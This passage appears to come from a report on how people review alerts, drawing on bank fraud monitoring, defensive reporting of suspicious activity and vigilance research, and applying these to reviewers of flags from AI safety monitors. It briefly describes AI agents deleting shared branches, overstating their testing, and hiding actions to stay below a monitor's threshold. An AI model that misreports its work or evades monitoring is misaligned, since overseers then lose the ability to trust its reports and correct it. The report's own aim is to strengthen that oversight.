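| Share that were fraudulent | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Fraud caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Honest payments declined | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Average time | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

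In the 2021 experiment, seeing the score made the analysts faster but lowered their sensitivity (d′) from about 0.6 to 0.2, leaving them barely better than chance. In the 2022 experiment, it made them both faster and more accurate, and d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.2.

The main change was the share of fraud. Jesus and colleagues had built a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate of 15%. The latter suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be fairly uncommon may do worse when half the cases are fraudulent. The 2021 fall in accuracy could also be partly chance, since it was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). In both experiments the analysts worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the improvement in 2022, but it can't explain the decline in 2021.

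Accuracy can mislead here too, since someone who approved every payment in 2022 would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in either condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated what the mistakes cost. They counted a missed fraud as three times the value of the payment, and a wrongly declined payment as 0.8 times its value, because the customer might not try again and might never come back. The analysts' mistakes cost the retailer 9.5% of the possible revenue when they saw only the details and 8.9% when they also saw the score, which was not a significant difference. If all the payments were the same size, approving everything would cost about 13%, so the analysts were worth having despite their lower accuracy.

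Most of the time saved in 2022 came from analysts asking for help less often. They could refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, and the researchers added ten minutes for each referral. Analysts referred 5.9% of payments when they saw only the details and 2.2% when they also saw the score. The difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

The researchers also tested whether explaining the score, by listing the six features that most influenced it, helped the analysts. The explanations slowed the analysts down without making their decisions measurably better, and lists of randomly chosen features worked about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision 27 to 36% of the time with real explanations, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. If reviewers of AI monitor flags respond the same way, a monitor that explains its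 flags could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

The million-action example assumed that reviewers recognize 80% of the real dangers they read, but these professionals caught only about half of the fraud in the kind of case they knew best. The payments were hard, so the analysts might do better on easier ones. On the other hand, one analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were far fewer payments to review in the time. With only three analysts, the studies are too small to measure how much reviewers differ.

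### Which of these problems do AI monitors share?

Bank monitoring, like AI monitoring, has a rare target. Redhead estimates that fewer than one transaction in 20,000 leads to a report, compared with the base rate of one in 10,000 in the million-action example. Reports are an imperfect count of crimes, but the scale is similar, and such low rates lead to the same flood of false alerts that Axelsson predicted for intrusion detection.

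Banks also face people who change their behavior to avoid detection. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. Because this threshold is well known, some criminals break up their deposits to stay under it, which is called structuring, and banks have to look for that too. Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that sorted alerts by type, 18% of alerts were about structuring. Similarly, fraudsters who find a careless merchant bring more fraud to it, and Amarasinghe and colleagues included this effect in the cost of missed fraud.

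This applies to only some of what AI monitors look for. The agent that deleted the shared branches made a mistake and wasn't trying to stay below a threshold. A person who uses an agent to commit a crime can learn what gets flagged and work around it, and an agent that hides what it has done might do the same. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes would probably overstate how often a monitor catches either of them.

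The labels on AI flags can be as good as those for card fraud or as poor as those for money laundering. The user whose branches disappeared can say at once whether they wanted that, much as a cardholder can say whether a charge is theirs. But if an agent exaggerates how well it tested its work, the user may never find out, and the only label will be a reviewer's opinion of the transcript. AI companies do have an advantage over banks because they can usually see most of what the agent did, while a bank sees only the money that passes through its own accounts.

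An AI company can still repeat the banks' mistake by logging every closed flag as a false positive. If it then adjusts the monitor to raise fewer flags like those, the monitor will become less likely to flag the kinds of problems that reviewers overlooked. The log should at least distinguish flags that someone confirmed were harmless, by asking the user or checking the agent's work, from flags that a reviewer simply closed.

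## Do banks report too much, and does it matter?

Banks close most of their alerts without telling the authorities, but they may still report many customers whom they don't really suspect. Regulators call this defensive filing. Banks have an incentive to do it because they risk a fine and bad publicity if they fail to report a customer who turns out to be a launderer, whereas reporting an innocent customer takes some staff time but isn't punished.

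### Why banks report when in doubt

In a speech to bankers and lawyers, William Fox, then the director of FinCEN, defined defensive filing as reporting something that isn't really suspicious (*Remarks of William J. Fox*, 2004). Banks must file a report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that money comes from crime, that a customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Banks were filing more and more reports that didn't meet this standard, often because their lawyers or risk managers recommended it.

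Fox thought the government was partly responsible. Federal prosecutors in Mississippi had recently made one bank forfeit $40 million for failing to file reports and for filing inaccurate ones. Fox said that banks expecting criminal prosecution for such failures would naturally report anything unusual. FinCEN also kept hearing of examiners who judged a bank by comparing the number of reports it filed with the number filed by banks of similar size. That test makes a bank with honest customers look negligent, and every bank that files more to avoid standing out raises the number its competitors have to match.

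Fox argued that unnecessary reports make all reports less valuable to the police, while acknowledging that software might be able to pick out the useful ones. Storing the extra reports is cheap, but they also put innocent people into a government database. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

The number of reports has kept growing. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* found that American banks filed 927,000 SARs in 2014, about 55% more than the pre-2001 trend would have produced. The Patriot Act of 2001 extended the reporting duty to more kinds of business but didn't widen what banks themselves had to report. The 55% estimate is rough because the earlier trend covers only the first few years of the system. In 2025, banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million SARs, 8% more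 than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The accounting firm's total for all institutions that year is 4.1 million, while FinCEN's for fiscal 2025 is 4.8 million. The two probably count differently, but both show growth.

Growth in the number of reports doesn't by itself prove that banks file defensively. People also make more payments than they did in 2001, monitoring software has improved, and inflation has pushed more transactions over the $5,000 level at which banks must generally report.

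### How more reports can carry less information

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) formalizes Fox's claim that unnecessary reports devalue the rest. In its model, a bank watches payments and a government decides which ones to investigate. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are laundering. The bank can pay to check each payment, which gives it a private signal, high or low, that is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering payments and 990 of the innocent ones, so 8.3% of high-signal payments are laundering. Of the 8,920 low-signal payments, 10 are laundering, or about 0.1%.

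The bank then chooses which payments to report. In the model, it can't tell the government how suspicious a payment looked. The government sees only whether there is a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If a payment has a probability q of being laundering, the government chooses the chance I of discovering the truth that maximizes

qIρh − kI²

Here h is the harm from laundering, ρ is the share of that harm that a prosecution undoes, and k reflects the cost of investigating. Because the cost rises with the square of I, the government's best choice is I = qρh/2k. It therefore investigates a payment in proportion to q, the chance that the payment is laundering.

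The government fines a bank if it discovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent payment. The table shows what happens at three levels of fine. In each case ρh/2k is 6, so the government can investigate about 600 payments.

| | Low fine | Moderate fine | Very high fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bank check payments? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payments reported | 0 | 1,080 | 10,000 |
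| Share of reports that are laundering | n/a | 8.3% | 1% |
| Laundering payments caught | 6 | 45 | 6 |

With a moderate fine, the bank reports only the high-signal payments, and the government uses 540 of its 600 investigations on them. With a very high fine, the bank reports every payment. The government then knows no more than if it had received no reports, so it spreads its 600 investigations over all 10,000 payments and catches 6. This is worse than having no fine, because the bank has also paid to check and report everything.

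The bank reports a low-signal payment when the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of a report. In the example, such a payment has about a 1 in 900 chance of being laundering, and the government would discover the laundering about 1 time in 150, so the chance of a fine is about 1 in 133,000. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. If that costs $100, the bank is better off reporting every payment once the fine for a missed case exceeds about $13 million. If checking a payment costs $1, the bank won't check payments at all when the fine is below $195,000.

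The model surprisingly implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that worries more about laundering investigates more, which already makes a bank more likely to pay a fine for a missed case. If the government in the example doubled its investigations, the highest fine that avoids over-reporting would drop from $13 million to under $7 million. Takáts therefore considered the higher fines that followed the Patriot Act an understandable mistake.

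Takáts proposed lowering fines and perhaps guaranteeing banks with good reporting records a period without fines. He also suggested charging a fee for each report. Raising the cost of a report from $100 to $200 would double the highest safe fine, and the government could return the fees to banks as a group so the industry wouldn't be worse off. By the same reasoning, technology that makes reports cheaper to write makes over-reporting more likely unless a fee offsets the savings.

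### Does the model describe real banks?

Takáts compared the model with American data and found a similar pattern. Fines and restitution for money laundering offenses rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant.

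This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Prosecutions began to fall two years before the Patriot Act, and federal agencies had other priorities after the September 11 attacks. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offense, so a SAR that helped convict someone of a worse crime wouldn't appear in the count. Takáts also called the evidence scattered and presented the remedies as suggestions for debate.

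Real banks are also far from reporting everything. The large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts. If banks over-report, the extra reports are of doubtful cases, and only some information is lost. How much this matters depends on what the police can do with the extra reports.

In the earlier example, two banks' software raised the same 10,000 alerts. The first bank sent 400 reports, 300 of them about real launderers. The second, which feared blame, sent 1,500, including 500 about real launderers. If the police can investigate only 300 reports from each bank and pick them at random, they find 225 launderers among the first bank's reports and 100 among the second's. If they can investigate every report, they find 300 and 500. Whether defensive filing helps or does harm therefore depends on how many reports the police can investigate.

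Even police with little time could benefit from the longer list if they knew which reports to read first, so the model's assumption that a report contains only the label "suspicious" matters a lot. Real SARs include names, amounts and a written account of what happened, which investigators can use to sort them. But a bank that files to protect itself has no reason to admit that its suspicion is weak.

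In Takáts's model, the government reads reports to decide whom to investigate, but many investigators start with a suspect and search the database for the name. A report about an innocent person takes up almost none of their time, because nobody looks for it, while a weak report about a real criminal may be valuable years later. Judging by FinCEN's figures, searching for a known suspect seems to be the more common use. Only about one in ten IRS criminal cases began with a SAR, but at least 70% had one about the main subject. Agencies searched the database 63.9 million times that year, although some of these searches were probably automatic, and the searches also covered other kinds of reports.

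In surveys, most investigators say bank reports help their work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and that they most often found the reports relevant for identifying new subjects or expanding a case. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* adds that 59% had used them to start or assist new investigations. FinCEN more recently surveyed about 1,400 users and found that 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, but it warned that the low response rate might affect the results.

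These surveys cover the whole database, including routine reports of large cash transactions, and show that it is useful overall. They don't show whether the police would notice losing the least suspicious 10% of SARs, which is the question that matters for defensive filing. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies give FinCEN only limited data on how they use the reports, so FinCEN can't easily find out.

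### Banks that prefer not to know

Takáts assumes that banks distort their reports only because they fear fines. But banks also earn money from customers, including criminal ones. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues argue that banks under pressure to raise profits become lax about reporting, and that criminals notice.

In their model, a lax bank reports a smaller share of its suspicious customers, which lowers the number of SARs it files. But criminals move to banks where they're less likely to be reported, which raises that number. If enough of them move, the lax bank files more SARs than a strict one.

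American county data support the second effect. Counties where a few banks dominated and competition was weaker had fewer SARs per person. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with 11 to 16% fewer SARs per person. Banks with more capital also filed fewer. To test whether profits were the cause, the researchers used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to banks with branches in gas-producing areas. SARs then fell in unrelated states where those banks also had branches. The relationship between profits and SARs held when the researchers controlled for local crime, which they measured using reports from casinos and other businesses.

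Gao and colleagues also tested directly for defensive filing. They reasoned that if banks filed SARs merely to protect themselves, the number of SARs shouldn't predict which banks later broke the rules. They found that banks with more SARs were more likely to commit a violation. But defensive filing could produce the same pattern, because a bank may file more when regulators are already examining it, and that examination may then uncover a violation. The study is therefore weaker evidence against defensive filing than it is for the importance of profit pressure.

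If banks ignore profitable criminals, lowering fines could make things worse. In Takáts's terms, a bank that profits from not checking needs a higher minimum fine to make it check. Both problems could occur in the same bank, with the compliance department reporting harmless small customers while the sales staff avoid asking about a large one. SAR counts can't be used to tell which problem is bigger, because fear of fines and criminal customers both raise them. An examiner who compares banks by their SAR counts, as Fox described, is therefore using an ambiguous measure.

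### What regulators have changed

American regulators now say they want fewer low-value reports. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the federal banking agencies published answers to four questions about SARs. John Hurley, a Treasury official, said that reports should help the police without "overwhelming the system with noise." Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the guidance clarifies existing duties and adds no new ones. For example, a bank need not file just because a transaction is close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, but only if it has reason to suspect that the customer is breaking the law.

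Another answer in the guidance reduces the work of deciding not to file. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* recounts banks' complaints that examiners expected ever more paperwork to justify these decisions. If closing a case takes as much writing as reporting it, a bank saves no work by closing it, and reporting is safer. The guidance, which America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* reproduces, states that no rule requires banks to document decisions not to file. Closing a case therefore takes less work, which affects the bank's choice in much the same way as Takáts's fee for reporting one. However, anyone who later wants to check whether the bank closed the right cases will have fewer records to use.

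A larger change is still pending. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would focus enforcement on significant or systemic failures. According to FinCEN's summary, once a bank had set up a proper program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, as JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes. The consultancy K2 Integrity says the proposal doesn't revise the requirements for SARs themselves.

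The proposal resembles Takáts's advice to lower fines, since a bank would be less likely to be penalized for a single missed case. Gao and colleagues' findings suggest a risk that some banks would use the extra freedom to check less. Haque (2026) reports in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that people in the industry disagree about whether the result would be smarter or weaker supervision. The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026.

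The Treasury is also considering higher dollar thresholds for reports, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A FinCEN analysis cited by GAO found that doubling the thresholds would have cut banks' SARs by 21% in 2018, and reports of large cash transactions by 65%. Police agencies told GAO that they feared losing useful information. A higher dollar threshold removes small cases rather than doubtful ones, so it would reduce the number of reports but do little to reduce defensive filing. A bank that fears blame for missing a large case would still report every large case it had doubts about.

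### When a reviewer gets the blame

People who review flags from AI monitors can face the same incentives as banks. Suppose a company's first reviewer can close a flag or escalate it to an engineer, who has time to investigate 50 cases a day. Everyone can see who closed a flag if the agent turns out to have done something dangerous, but an engineer who is sent a harmless flag loses some time and probably forgets about it.

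At the strict threshold in the million-action example, the reviewer receives 70 true flags and about 1,000 false ones a day. If the reviewer correctly suspects 80% of the true flags and wrongly suspects 10% of the false ones, escalating only the suspicious flags sends the engineer 156 cases, of which 56 are real. If the engineer picks 50 of those at random, about 18 will be real. A reviewer who escalates everything sends 1,070 cases, and a random 50 will include about 3 real ones, the same as if the company had not paid for the first review.

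A little fear is enough to produce this result. Among the 914 flags that look harmless to the reviewer, 14 are really dangerous, or about 1 in 65. If the blame for closing a dangerous flag is more than 65 times as bad as the trouble of escalating one, the reviewer is better off escalating every flag. When escalating takes one click and a missed danger could get someone fired, the ratio is probably much higher than that. If the company discovers only one in ten wrongly closed flags, though, the blame has to be 650 times as bad. A company that starts checking closed flags more thoroughly should therefore punish honest mistakes less, for the same reason that Takáts's fines should fall when the government investigates more.

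The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment escalated only 2 to 6% of payments. They were judging past payments, so a mistake couldn't cause a loss they'd be blamed for. They might escalate more in their regular jobs.

An AI company has remedies that a bank regulator lacks, because it employs both the reviewer and the engineer. It can let the reviewer attach a probability to each escalation, so the engineer can start with the worst cases. It can judge reviewers by whether a closure was reasonable on the evidence they had. It can also require a short written reason for escalating, to discourage needless escalations. That reason should take about as long to write as the reason for closing a flag. Otherwise the paperwork will favor one decision over the other, a problem like the one banks complained about.

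The company can also separate keeping a record from asking for someone's attention. A SAR does both at once. A reviewer who has slight doubts about a flag could instead close it with a note, and investigators could search those notes if the same agent or user later caused trouble. This would preserve most of what the police value in old SARs without filling the engineer's queue. The notes would raise the same privacy concern that Fox had, since some would describe users who had done nothing wrong.

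### When stopping the agent costs money

Reviewers of AI monitor flags can also face the opposite pressure, to dismiss too many. When a reviewer stops an AI agent, the company that sells or uses it loses money, customers wait, work goes unfinished, and the people who wanted the task done complain immediately. The harm from a missed flag may appear months later or fall on someone outside the company. If managers measure reviewers by how many flags they clear per hour or how rarely they interrupt a customer, reviewers will learn to close doubtful cases.

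Commercial pressure can affect the monitor as well as the people. The second pass in Claude Code's classifier, for example, greatly reduces the number of wrongly blocked actions but lets more dangerous ones through. That may well be the right choice for a tool that people use all day. But any company with such a tool benefits immediately from fewer interruptions, so it has a reason to accept this tradeoff even when the extra misses aren't worth it.

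Gao and colleagues' work suggests that some customers may also respond to how strictly a provider reviews flags. A person who wants to use an agent for crime will prefer a provider that rarely stops agents, just as launderers seem to prefer lax banks. A provider that relaxed its review might then attract more of these people and see more true flags.

The two pressures don't reliably cancel out, because they can affect different people or different kinds of flag. A reviewer who fears blame may escalate every flag that mentions a password, while a manager who fears losing a customer tells the team to ignore flags on that customer's agents. The company's overall escalation rate could still look normal, so managers would have to look at which flags people escalate and which they close to see which pressure is stronger.

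## How do rare targets and false alarms change a reviewer's judgement?

Blame and commercial pressure give reviewers reasons to favor one answer. In laboratory experiments, people's judgment also shifts without such reasons, depending on how rare the danger is, how long they have been watching, how often earlier alarms were false, and how much they trust an alarm system when it is silent.

### Rare targets

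In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial baggage images for targets. When prevalence, the share of images with a target, fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Reviewers see only the flagged actions, so the prevalence they face is the monitor's precision. In the million-action example, precision was 6.5% at the strict threshold and 0.9% at the loose one, close to the 1% prevalence in that experiment. A looser threshold therefore gives reviewers more to read and probably makes them more likely to miss a real danger when they reach it.

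The rarity of each kind of target matters too. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analyzed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game about finding banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, a reviewer who sees leaked passwords every day and a tampered clock once a year may be good at spotting the passwords but miss the clock.

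Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues later gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with banned objects scarce in every set but the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners were better at spotting the objects in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over into the fifth.

### Why people demand more evidence

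People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1 to 30% and one of 40 to 60%. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, barely changed. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high, but the direction was very consistent. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%, which is the range of the loose queue.

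A higher criterion can be a sensible response to rare targets. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity d′ of 2 reads 1,000 flags, of which 10 are real. If p is the share of flags that are real, the criterion that gives the fewest errors is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

This criterion is 0 when half the flags are real and 2.3 when 1% are. The table compares a reviewer who keeps the criterion at 0 with one who raises it to 2.3.

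| | Criterion at 0 | Criterion at 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught (of 10) | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Harmless flags escalated (of 990) | 157 | 0.5 |
| Total errors | 159 | 9.5 |

The second reviewer is right 99% of the time and misses nine dangers out of ten. That makes sense only if missing a danger and escalating a harmless flag are equally bad. If missing a danger is W times as bad, the best criterion is ln[(1 − p)/(pW)] / d′, which returns to 0 when W is 99. A company that scores reviewers on their share of correct decisions therefore rewards them for missing rare dangers.

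### When feedback makes it worse

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, telling people after each case whether they were right was associated with a rise in the criterion that was larger by about one standard deviation (plausible range 0.1 to 1.9). Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in their miss rate, but they more often reported a T that wasn't there when Ts were rare.

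A likely explanation is that people learn from feedback how rare the targets are. Someone who keeps answering "no" and being told that this is correct comes to expect the next answer to be "no". Without feedback, the same person may start to worry about missing targets.

A reviewer's criterion can also stay high after targets stop being rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices to sort images of white blood cells into normal cells and blast cells, which are often a sign of leukemia. The share of blast cells began at 50% and fell to 20%. With feedback, the novices' criterion rose as blast cells became rarer. For those who had feedback first, the criterion stayed high in the next round, which had no feedback, and showed no sign of falling over 120 images, even though half the cells were blast cells again.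 Medical professionals responded to rarity and feedback in the same direction, but less strongly.

Reviewers of AI flags seldom get reliable feedback on every case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking IDs, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. But Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who only knew that targets were rare also demanded more evidence, and any experienced reviewer knows that most flags are false. The feedback reviewers do get is probably lopsided as well. An engineer may well tell a reviewer that an escalated flag was harmless, but nobody is likely to notice if the reviewer wrongly closes a flag.

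### Hours of watching

In 1943, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a test around a clock-like display. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a modern version in which a dot jumps around a circle every two seconds, and the participant presses a button when it makes a double jump. This happens 32 times in 33 minutes, or about once in thirty jumps. Mackworth's own sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people had trouble staying attentive.

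The decline in detection over a long watch is called the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on it. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

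Feedback helped in Mackworth's long watches, but in search experiments it tends to make people miss more rare targets. The tasks are too different to say which effect would be stronger in a review team. Perhaps any feedback on performance keeps bored people alert, but repeated messages of "correct, nothing there" also lead them to expect no target.

People can become less willing to report a target as a session goes on, especially when targets are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. People's criterion rose during the session, and rose more when targets were rarer, while their sensitivity stayed the same. One explanation is that people begin by overestimating how common targets are, then gradually lower their rate of "yes" answers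 to match what they see. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation.

Psychologists still disagree about whether sensitivity falls too. See and colleagues reviewed 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that it fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues objected that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If the criterion rises in such a task, the detection rate falls but the false alarm rate can barely fall, so the usual formula shows a loss of sensitivity even when there is none.

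To test this, they had participants watch a series of words and respond to names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which were tempting enough to cause false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets with the lures, the criterion still rose but the apparent loss of sensitivity vanished. Other researchers have disputed this argument, and Klein and Feltmate think that dismissing sensitivity loss in every kind of task goes too far.

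People may also stop looking for a while, and they then miss targets regardless of their sensitivity or criterion. When researchers reanalyzed one large dataset in a way that allowed for these lapses, they found evidence for lapses rather than for falling sensitivity. Lapses may also explain part of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

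A reviewer whose mind wanders probably needs a break, but a break probably wouldn't change the expectations of someone who reads every flag closely and has come to expect false alarms.

### When most alarms are false

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. Most alarms are then false, so people trust them less, respond more slowly and sometimes don't respond at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This resembles the government's response to worthless bank reports in Takáts's model, except that people learn to respond this way from experience.

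In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

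Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true. A person who responds to 25 of them at random will catch about 6 true ones and be right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch all 25 true ones. Ignoring the alarms is better if false alarms and misses are about equally bad, but responding to them all is better if misses are much worse.

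In the million-action example, 6.5% of the strict threshold's 1,070 daily flags are real. A reviewer who matched that rate, picking flags at random, would properly check about 70 and find fewer than five real dangers. At the loose threshold, the reviewer would check about 90 of 10,089 flags and find at most one real danger on a typical day. These figures assume that reviewers would behave as the students did, even though the alarms are far less reliable than any in the experiment. Unlike the students, a full-time reviewer can usually learn something from a glance at a flag and has no other task to get back to. The results probably apply better to an engineer who gets flags in the middle of other work.

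### Trusting the silence

An alarm system can change what people do even when no alarm sounds. Researchers call it compliance when people act on an alarm, and reliance when they relax because none has sounded. A simple prediction is that false alarms reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance.

The evidence on how false alarms affect compliance is mixed. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants watched road scenes for hazards with the help of warning sounds. They ignored the warnings when these included false alarms as well as misses, even in the more reliable of two conditions. The paper cites earlier simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance and sometimes slowed responses in critical events, and others in which compliance hardly changed. It also cites work by Breznitz and by Dixon and colleagues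 for the view that too many false alarms lead people to ignore a system.

One of the simulator studies found that false alarms could even help. Drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable warning system were less affected when it missed something, presumably because they were still watching the road. Whether false alarms do more harm than misses therefore depends partly on whether people can watch for the danger themselves. Distrust of the system keeps them watching if they can, but if the alarm is their only source of information, they have no other way to detect the danger.

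Someone who reviews only flags is in the second position, because they never see the actions the monitor let through. Reliance is a bigger issue for people who work alongside an agent. When Claude Code asked users to approve each command, they had a chance to notice if it was about to delete a shared branch. With an automated check in place, they have less reason to look. At the strict threshold in the million-action example, 30 dangerous actions a day pass without a flag. Some of them would be obvious to the user or the engineer who runs the server, if they were still paying attention.

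### What helped in the laboratory

Many attempts to make people better at finding rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Only one of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy interrupted the search with bursts of displays in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

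Becker and colleagues compared two ways of helping people detect rare targets. Their 102 students each searched 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them, and got no feedback on their answers. Some students also searched a burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of which contained a T. Others got feedback on 50 test displays scattered through the search, all of which contained a T. Both methods improved detection by about the same amount, and neither measurably increased false alarms.

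In a second experiment, 160 students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When only Ts appeared in the test displays, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A third experiment used eye tracking and found that people looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen more often in the tests, which may explain the result. A company that showed its reviewers examples of leaked passwords might therefore make them better at finding leaked passwords but no better at finding anything else.

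The gains were modest. In the last experiment, with 81 students, detection of the target that appeared most often in the tests rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. It rose even for students who got no feedback on the test displays, so the main cause was probably that targets seemed more common. Becker and colleagues measured the benefit while the tests were still going on, and a block with tests took about 20 minutes at the students' average speed, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last. The airport screeners' improvement lasted into the next set of bags, after the frequent targets had stopped.

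However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

Changing the question had a larger effect. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, but the effect came back when other researchers also asked people whether the item they had chosen was really a target.

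A review team could use a version of this by asking each reviewer to escalate the most suspicious flag in every batch of ten. At the strict threshold, that would send 107 flags a day to the engineer. Reviewers couldn't close every flag out of habit, but whenever a batch contained two real dangers, they would have to leave one unescalated.

False feedback can make people overcorrect. Caruso and colleagues describe how Kunar and colleagues told participants in a mammogram task that they had missed more cancers than they really had. The participants became so ready to report cancer that the usual effect of rare targets reversed. A company that misled its reviewers this way could also lose their trust once they found out.

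### From letters on a screen to agent transcripts

Short visual tasks may understate the risk that a reviewer stops looking too early. Students in these experiments took about three seconds to decide that a display had no target, whereas someone reviewing an agent's transcript may have hundreds of pages to read. Even with only 24 letters on the screen, students in Becker and colleagues' study looked at about 16 or 17 before deciding that there was no target. Without test displays, they missed 32% of targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked directly at the target. A reviewer who expects a transcript to be harmless could easily stop reading before the one command that matters.

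The vigilance experiments probably apply less well to transcript review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments usually disappear within moments, whereas medical images stay in view until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays in view, so a reviewer whose attention drifts can reread it. Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent, a leading researcher in the field, concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays in view. If transcript reviewers do get worse during a shift, it may be because they read less of each transcript, rather than because they fail to notice what they read.

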